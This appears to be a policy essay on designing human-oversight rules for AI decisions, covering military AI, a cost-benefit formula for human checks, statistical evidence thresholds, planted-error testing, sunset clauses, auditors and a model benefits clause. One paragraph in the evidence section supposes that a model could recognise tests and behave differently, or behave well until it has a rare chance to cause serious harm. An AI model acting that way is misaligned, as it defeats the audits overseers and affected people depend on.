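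Between those two dates, Donald Trump met Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the next day that both sides agreed "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". He also said humans should be involved in "any" military decision AI makes, a much wider promise.

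China's published account is vaguer. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports Xi saying that the two countries should ensure AI always remains under human control, but it doesn't mention weapons or an agreement on the subject. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists the results of the two countries' September summit, including an AI dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents, but doesn't mention human control of weapons. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither government has explained how the understanding will work.

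Under Bessent's narrower wording, one officer could approve an operation and software could then choose every target. Even a person who approves each target may provide little oversight. In April 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 reported intelligence officers' accounts of a system called Lavender, which marked suspected militants in Gaza for attack. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that it was a man. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and said analysts had to examine each target independently. If the officers' account is accurate, a human approved each strike, so the strikes would have complied even with Bessent's wider promise.

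## How to write a human-oversight rule that follows the evidence

A rule that requires only human approval sets no standard for what the approval must achieve, so a 20-second glance can satisfy it. Where people can count errors and put a rough price on them, a lawmaker can set a standard using six numbers.

| Symbol | Meaning | Starting value |
|---|---|---|
| *p* | Share of the machine's outputs that are wrong | 5% |
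| *c* | Catch rate | 60% |
| *L* | Loss from each error that gets through | £1,000 |
| *f* | Share of correct outputs that the checker wrongly overturns | 2% |
| *M* | Loss from each output wrongly overturned | £1,000 |
| *s* | Cost of one check | £5 |

On an average case, the checker prevents a loss of *pcL*. She also causes a loss of (1 − *p*)*fM* by overturning outputs that were right, and her time costs *s*. She is worth having when

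*pcL* > (1 − *p*)*fM* + *s*

With the starting values, she prevents 0.05 × 0.6 × £1,000 = £30 of loss per case and costs 0.95 × 0.02 × £1,000 + £5 = £24.

| Situation | Loss prevented per case | Loss caused, plus cost of the check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | £30 | £24 | Keep the check |
| Machine improves to 1% errors | £6 | £24.80 | Obsolete |
| Catch rate falls to 20%, with 5% errors | £10 | £24 | Ceremonial |
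| 1% errors, but each costs £100,000 | £600 | £24.80 | Keep the check |

In the obsolete case, most of the £24.80 comes from good outputs that the checker spoils, so the check wouldn't be worth doing even if she worked for free. If nothing else changes, the check costs more than it saves once the machine's error rate falls below about 4%.

By the formula, the check in the ceremonial case also isn't worth keeping, but repealing it would leave people with a machine that is wrong 5% of the time. A lawmaker should redo the calculation using the catch rate that a properly supported checker could reach. If the check would then be worth having, the lawmaker should fix it rather than repeal it.

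*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives nearly the same test for software that reads invoices and bank statements. The test combines the errors a reviewer misses with those she introduces. In the starting example these come to 3.9% of cases, so review costs £39 in errors and £5 in time, compared with £50 in errors without review. The saving is again £6. The paper also explains why one threshold will not suit every use of the same software. A misread date hardly matters in a search index, but it can be expensive if it sets a filing deadline.

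The formula treats the six numbers as independent, which they aren't. People are worse at spotting things that rarely appear, so the catch rate may fall as the machine improves, and a check can become a formality before it becomes unnecessary. Developers may also test software less carefully if they expect somebody to catch its mistakes. The formula also leaves out the value of a hearing and of having somebody to hold responsible, and it counts a £1,000 loss the same whether it falls on a bank or on a family with no savings.

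### How much evidence removal needs

Suppose a system has handled *n* cases without a failure. If its failure rate were *r*, the chance of seeing no failures would be (1 − *r*)^*n*. That chance drops to 5% when *r* is about 3/*n*, so a regulator can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/*n*. Showing that a system fails less than once in 10,000 cases therefore takes about 30,000 cases without a failure. If one case fails, it takes about 47,000 cases.

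Somebody also has to check that the cases were clean. At £5 a check, 30,000 checks cost £150,000, which a national agency can afford but a small town cannot. The cases must be independent of one another. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* warns against counting invoices from one supplier's template as separate trials, because software that reads one correctly will probably read the others correctly.

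This method doesn't work for rare disasters. If an error could kill thousands of people, a tolerable rate might be one in ten million, and nobody can collect 30 million error-free cases of a decision that comes up twice a year. For such decisions, regulators have to rely on understanding the system and limiting what it can do.

Changes to a model cause a different problem, because clean cases count as evidence only for the version that handled them. An office with 1,000 cases a month needs two and a half years to collect 30,000, and by then its supplier will probably have replaced the model several times. The office could save some time by running the old and new versions on the same cases and investigating only those where they disagree, but this would miss any mistake that both versions make.

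The calculation also assumes that a system behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. If a model can recognise a test, 30,000 clean test cases show only how it behaves in tests. Auditors can avoid this problem by checking a random sample of ordinary decisions after the system has made them. But this wouldn't reveal a system that behaves well until it gets a rare chance to do something very harmful.

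### Naming the job and the cases

A rule that states the human's job gives inspectors something to measure. Lawmakers often fall instead into what Crootof and colleagues call the "MABA-MABA trap", after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". They notice that software is bad at something, such as judging unusual circumstances, and add a person who is good at it, expecting the pair to have the strengths of both. But a hurried person who defers to the software may add very little. Crootof and colleagues recommend regulating the person and the machine as one system.

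British law partly specifies the human reviewer's job. *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), a law enforcement provision whose amended text came fully into force in February 2026, treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. In *Meaningful human involvement*, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, illustrates the same phrase with a recruitment example. A manager weighs a successful candidate's score, profile and answers, but rejects another candidate with one click because the software gave a low score. Only the decision about the successful candidate had meaningful human involvement. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) reports that organisations apply the idea inconsistently.

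A rule requiring reviewers to "read the applicant's answers and decide whether they justify rejection" would be easier to enforce than one requiring "meaningful" oversight. The main weakness of naming a specific task is that lawmakers may choose one that nobody can do, such as finding errors that leave no trace in the file.

Lawmakers can also limit the requirement to a narrow class of decisions. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests requiring a person to approve individual decisions only when they exceed a certain value or affect vulnerable people, because reviewers rubber-stamp decisions when they have too many cases.

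*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) estimates what better targeting could save in SNAP, the US food-benefit programme. It uses audit data to simulate two kinds of check before payment. In one, a statistical model uses risk scores to pick out households, and a reviewer searches parts of their files, spending 10 minutes on each part and correcting the errors there half the time. In the other, an AI system flags a specific discrepancy, which a reviewer checks in five minutes and, if it is a real error, corrects 80% of the time. Using risk scores alone cost about seven times as much as combining them with the AI's flags.

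Those times and success rates are assumptions, and so is the AI's ability to flag 80% of the errors visible in a file. The result is a good reason to run a trial but a weak basis for a law. Chohlas-Wood also assumes that the AI cannot detect income from a job the applicant never mentioned, since nothing in the file would show it.

When a rule covers only a narrow class of cases, people may be tempted to move cases out of that class. An agency that must check every refusal above £500 might split one refusal of £900 into two that fall below the limit. IRGC's *Planning Adaptive Risk Regulation* (2016), a conference report from a Swiss-based centre on risk, describes a proposal for "red teams" to look for such tricks before a rule takes effect, when it is still easy to change.

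A regulator must also measure each class separately. If disabled applicants file 2% of claims, software that gets all of their claims wrong and every other claim right is still 98% accurate overall.

### Removing the person in stages

Staged permission lets an operator remove the human from a few low-risk cases first and from more as evidence accumulates. California's permits for automated vehicles work this way. IRGC gives the European Medicines Agency's "adaptive pathways" as another example. The agency can approve a drug first for the patients who stand to benefit most, then use data from their treatment to decide whether to approve it more widely.

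*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) offers some theoretical support for controlling the pace. It models a technology whose risks people discover partly by using it more and partly by waiting, and finds that an adaptive cap on how fast its use can grow gives the best guarantee against the worst case. For a benefits office, the regulator might cap the monthly increase in claims the software decides alone, and adjust that cap as audit results come in.

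Stages are most informative when the operator chooses the first cases at random. If officials choose the easiest tenth of claims for the software to decide alone, good results on those claims are weak evidence of how it would handle the rest. MASAI, the Swedish mammogram trial, avoided this problem by assigning women to the two arrangements at random.

The main weakness is that an early stage may not include the conditions that cause trouble later. Going slowly can also delay gains in safety. According to IRGC, Nidhi Kalra of the research organisation RAND argued that automated cars might reduce deaths sooner if governments allowed them when they were only slightly safer than human drivers, or arguably even a little less safe, because the cars would improve faster in use. But the people hurt in the meantime might never have agreed to take part.

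### Testing checkers with planted errors

Airports have measured the catch rates of their security screeners for many years. Software adds X-ray images of guns, knives and bombs to the scans of passengers' bags, usually 1% to 4% of them, and records whether the screener notices. When screeners report a suspected threat, they find out immediately whether it was planted. If it was, they look at the bag again without the added image, in case it hid a real threat. The tests also keep screeners in practice at finding things they would otherwise almost never see.

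Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed nearly 1.2 million planted images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. Performance on these images predicted performance in nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint.

About 100 images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between people and the rest was chance. That is enough for a first indication or for judging a group. For decisions about an individual's job or training, Buser and colleagues cite a recommended minimum of 0.8 and ideally more than 0.9. By their formula, reaching 0.8 would take about 170 images and reaching 0.9 about 390. An official who handles 40 claims a day, 3% of them planted, would need about four months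 to see 100 planted claims. A monthly catch rate for a whole office is therefore much more trustworthy than one for each official.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes a study of 36 people overseeing a coding agent that shows why such tests are needed. Participants were confident in their work but missed defects that produced no visible failure, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence of particular faults. Asking them whether they were attentive would not have revealed this. Bauer argues that a provider can certify its oversight capability only by promising to pay when the oversight fails, because nobody can see that capability in the provider's output. Such a promise could complement planted errors, which measure the capability before anyone gets hurt.

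The machine should be right in some of the planted cases, so that the test also counts false alarms. Some airport systems can do this by showing screeners whole images of harmless bags.

The main weakness is that testers can plant only the errors they have thought of, and they may make those errors too obvious. Buser and colleagues cite an earlier study in which screeners considered about a third of the planted images unrealistic. In their own study, the results were reliable only when the images were hard enough that screeners missed more than a tenth of them.

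### Time and authority to disagree

A rule can require enough time for each check and protect people who disagree with the machine. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI-built software, proposes allowing more time for each decision than a competent reviewer needs, then comparing the median review time with the time allowed. If a decision cannot wait for a competent review, the paper recommends letting the machine act alone within fixed limits rather than sending it to a reviewer who cannot review it properly in time.

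It also recommends that reviewers record their own judgment before they see the machine's recommendation. This takes longer, but an experiment described in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* suggests that it helps. People who saw a score relied too heavily on it, and their decisions were no more accurate than before.

Legislators may choose the wrong amount of time. The EU lets airport screeners inspect X-ray images for only 20 minutes at a time so that their performance doesn't decline. But according to *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, little is known about how performance changes over time, and many airports would find longer sessions more practical. A minimum review time also doesn't ensure that officials use it to review, since an official who must keep a file open for five minutes can do something else for most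 of them.

A reviewer's authority to overrule the software is easier to write into a rule. The rule could, for example, bar employers from setting a target for how often staff agree with the software, which UnitedHealth's subsidiary reportedly did. Even then, a reviewer who never overrules software known to make errors is a warning sign. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* suggests comparing how often people overrule the software with its measured error rate.

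### Sunset clauses and review clauses

A rule with a sunset clause expires unless the legislature renews it. Ranchordás, a legal scholar, argued in a 2015 article that when regulators cannot predict how a technology will develop, they should consider temporary rules that they test and review systematically. She also discussed "sunrise clauses", which delay a rule so that inventors have time to prepare for it.

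Legislatures often put time limits on laws without testing whether the laws work. Bar-Siman-Tov (2017), in *New Study Explores Relationship Between Temporary (Sunset) Legislation, Better Regulation*, studied temporary laws in Israel, which grew from about 3% of new legislation in the first parliament to 15% in the nineteenth. Most expired, contrary to the common belief that legislatures renew such laws indefinitely. But the study found little connection between temporary laws and experiments or better regulation.

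Parliament kept renewing the Locomotive Acts with hardly any discussion of the attendant, and an Israeli rule on firearms was renewed in a similar way. A critic of the rule told the news site Shomrim that it had been "renewed again and again without anyone collecting data on its implications" (*The political turmoil*).

American states have a longer record with sunset laws. Colorado passed one of the first general ones in 1976, but enthusiasm had faded by the 1990s and several states repealed or replaced theirs, according to the Archbridge Institute's *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws*. The Cicero Institute's *New Research* presents a more favourable study by its own Ryan Quandt. In Tennessee, agencies' rules expire within a year unless the legislature renews them, and Quandt credits this with raising output by about $3,000 per person. Quandt also estimates that laws putting an expiry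 date on whole agencies raise output by 27% to 60%, which is too large to believe. States that adopted these laws probably differed from the others in ways the study did not capture. Quandt's more useful conclusion is that a sunset clause works only if the threat of expiry is credible and the legislature has the staff to review what is expiring.

A useful rule with a review clause won't lapse by accident, but officials can ignore the clause. British departments must generally review major regulations within five years and consider whether they are still needed. The Regulatory Policy Committee's *Defra improves performance on Post Implementation Reviews, but other departments lag behind* (2025) reports that fewer than 40% of regulations get a review on time. The committee, which scrutinises regulation for the government, then began publishing a list of the missing reviews.

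Overdue reviews fell from more than 80 in April 2025 to 47 in December, but there were still 47 the following May. The committee's *Progress stalls on post-implementation reviews* (2026) says that some departments had made progress while new reviews became overdue. The energy department had missed two of its own deadlines. Publicity seems to have helped at first, but a department that ignored it faced no other consequence.

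Lawsuits can make an agency start a review it has put off. In 1977 the US Congress required the Environmental Protection Agency to review its main air quality standards every five years. *Planned adaptation in risk regulation* (McCray, Oye and Petersen, 2010) found that the agency often ran late and began several reviews only after opponents sued. But it did finish them, tightening some standards and relaxing others. Its rules on airborne particles first targeted visible black smoke, then changed as researchers learned that much smaller particles did more harm.

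### Changing a rule without a new Act

Legislators can set the purpose of a rule and let a regulator change its details. Britain's transport department used such a power to exempt trailers from the attendant rule as their brakes improved. But a regulator with this power may not use it. In IRGC's example, regulators once required extra metal in cast parts because they were unsure how strong the castings would be. Engineers now understand casting well, but the requirement remains.

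Both regulators and companies have reasons to leave old rules alone. According to IRGC, Kenneth Oye argued that regulators don't want to reopen a hard-won agreement, while companies like predictability and fear that any change will make rules stricter. A legislature can reduce these fears by deciding in advance what evidence would loosen or tighten the rule, and by requiring the regulator to respond when that evidence arrives. Similarly, when monitoring in the Dutch flood defence programme reaches a preset "signal standard", officials start preparing the next stage of work, such as strengthening a levee.

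A preset trigger can also restore a human check after the regulator has removed it. This protects people while investigators work out what went wrong, and it spares the regulator a long argument with a company that wants to continue. The trigger needs to be set carefully because even a system that meets the legal limit can make errors. Suppose the limit is one error in 10,000 cases and the system averages one in 20,000. Over 30,000 cases, it still has about a 78% chance of making at least one error, so a rule that restored the check after any single error would usually restore it for a system with half the permitted error rate.

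An error rate is a better trigger, with an exception for any single error serious enough to justify stopping at once. Automatic restoration has two further weaknesses. Companies have more reason to hide incidents that will make them lose their permission, and the people who used to do the checking may have left or lost their skills.

### Who runs the review

McCray and colleagues looked for American programmes that both gathered new evidence about existing rules and changed the rules in response. They examined 32 federal initiatives, mostly in health, safety and the environment, and found five that did both. Others were promises that nobody seemed to have carried out. The road safety regulator had published a series of studies of its past rules, but its staff could not name a rule that it had changed as a result.

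In all five successful programmes, one body assessed the evidence and another decided whether to change the rule. Air safety is the clearest example. After cargo doors failed on some DC-10 airliners, critics accused the manufacturer, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the White House of resisting the accident investigators' advice. Congress made the investigators fully independent in 1975. FAA staff can help investigate a crash but cannot join discussions of its probable cause. The investigators cannot change the FAA's rules, but they have made more than 10,000 recommendations across all forms of transport, and the authorities have adopted over 80% of them.

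Outsiders usually had to impose such arrangements. Congress created the air quality reviews, for instance, and McCray and colleagues found no agency that had enthusiastically promoted a system for correcting its own rules. They also point out that researchers have little reason to study a rule that everyone regards as permanent. Setting a firm date for reconsidering the rule gives researchers a reason to study it.

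An oversight rule for AI therefore needs an auditor who answers to neither the agency nor the software company. The auditor should have direct access to decisions and logs, because a company that controls the data can choose a sample that makes its system look good or, like SCHUFA, refuse to explain its scores by citing trade secrecy. The auditor should also manage the planted cases. In Britain an outside company, QinetiQ, creates and manages the planted images for airport screening, according to its page *Aviation Security Performance Improvement Using Threat Image Projection (TIP)*.

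Unions, suppliers and groups representing the people affected often know things the auditor doesn't, so they should be able to submit evidence and see the results, but they should not choose the sample or the auditor. The US National Academies similarly do not let the bodies that pay for a report choose the panel or approve its drafts. The auditor should publish the limits before collecting the data, so that nobody can change them to suit the result.

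The agency also has a stake in the result. From October 2027, American states whose SNAP payment error rate is 6% or more must pay part of the cost of benefits, which could be over a billion dollars a year for some of them. This gives states a strong incentive to be accurate. But the error rate comes from a random sample of households that receive benefits, as Chohlas-Wood explains, so a state could also lower it by refusing doubtful claims. The people it wrongly refused would not appear in the sample.

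Every month, state SNAP auditors re-examine the files of randomly chosen households, interview the recipients again and collect new information, so they can find errors they would miss if they only reread the files.

### A model clause for benefit claims

Benefit decisions suit a detailed rule. The ICO's guidance *What does the UK GDPR say about automated decision-making and profiling?* notes that the amount of a benefit can affect somebody's livelihood or ability to rent a home. An auditor willing to interview claimants can also count the errors. The following clause combines the tools above, using illustrative figures.

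1. The agency may let an AI system approve a claim in full. Before the agency refuses, reduces, stops or reclaims a benefit on the system's advice, a trained officer must read the claimant's evidence and decide whether it supports that result.
2. The agency must give officers the time that the Auditor finds a competent officer needs. It must not set targets for agreeing with the system.
3. Parliament appoints and funds the Auditor. Each month the Auditor must test officers with planted cases and investigate a random sample of real decisions, including refusals and decisions made without an officer. The Auditor must publish the results for each class of claim.
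4. If officers in a class catch fewer than half of the planted errors over three months, the agency must stop using the system's advice against claimants in that class until the Auditor confirms a repair.
5. If the Auditor is 95% confident that even well-supported officers would cost more than they save in a class, the Minister must, within 90 days, exempt a random tenth of its cases from checking or publish reasons for refusing. After six months within the Auditor's error limit, the Minister may exempt the rest.
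6. An exemption ends when the Auditor's best estimate of the error rate exceeds the limit, when the agency materially changes the system, or after two years unless the Minister renews it on new evidence. The agency must be able to resume checks within two weeks.
7. Every claimant may appeal to a person who took no part in the decision. No exemption affects this right.
8. Anyone affected may ask a court to enforce these duties.

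The expiry date applies to the exemption, so if ministers forget about it, the officers return. This could bring back a useless check for a while, but that usually does less harm than losing a useful one unnoticed. The clause also requires stronger evidence to remove officers than to restore them.

Suppose the system recommends 20,000 refusals a month, of which 5% are wrong, and the other numbers match the starting values of the checker formula. Better software then reduces the error rate to 1%, so the check now costs £18.80 more per case than it saves, or £376,000 a month. The Auditor investigates 1,000 refusals and finds ten wrong, which gives 95% confidence that the true rate is below about 1.7%. That is well below the break-even rate of 4%, so the Minister has to begin an exemption or explain in public why not. The Minister could still delay repeal with a bad explanation, but a court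 could at least require an explanation.

But if a wrong refusal typically led to an eviction and cost £25,000, the check would be worthwhile until errors fell to about one in 600, and the officers would stay.

Now suppose the software has not improved, but the agency doubles the officers' workload and their catch rate falls from 60% to 20%. The Auditor plants 300 errors over three months, and the officers catch about 60. The agency then can't use the system's advice for refusals until it repairs the officers' check, so it can't save money for long by overworking them. But in those three months, about 1,200 people lose benefits that the officers would have saved at their earlier catch rate. Monthly results would let the agency act sooner, but the clause doesn't require it to.

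The clause does worst when the Minister removes the check too early. Suppose the software is accurate for a year, the Minister exempts the whole class, and the government then changes how it calculates housing costs. The system misapplies the new rule, and 5% of refusals are wrong again. If the Auditor investigates 500 refusals a month, about 25 will be wrong, which is more than the 20 allowed by the 4% limit. The first month's sample still has roughly a one-in-five chance of falling within the limit.

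Even if the Auditor detects the problem at the end of the first month and officers return two weeks later, the agency will have wrongly refused about 1,500 people. Officers would have caught about 900 of those errors. Appeals and back payments will help some of these people, but probably too late for anyone who has missed the rent. Subsection 6 restores the officers when the agency changes the system, but in this example only the benefit rules changed. The clause should also end an exemption whenever the government changes the rules that the system applies.
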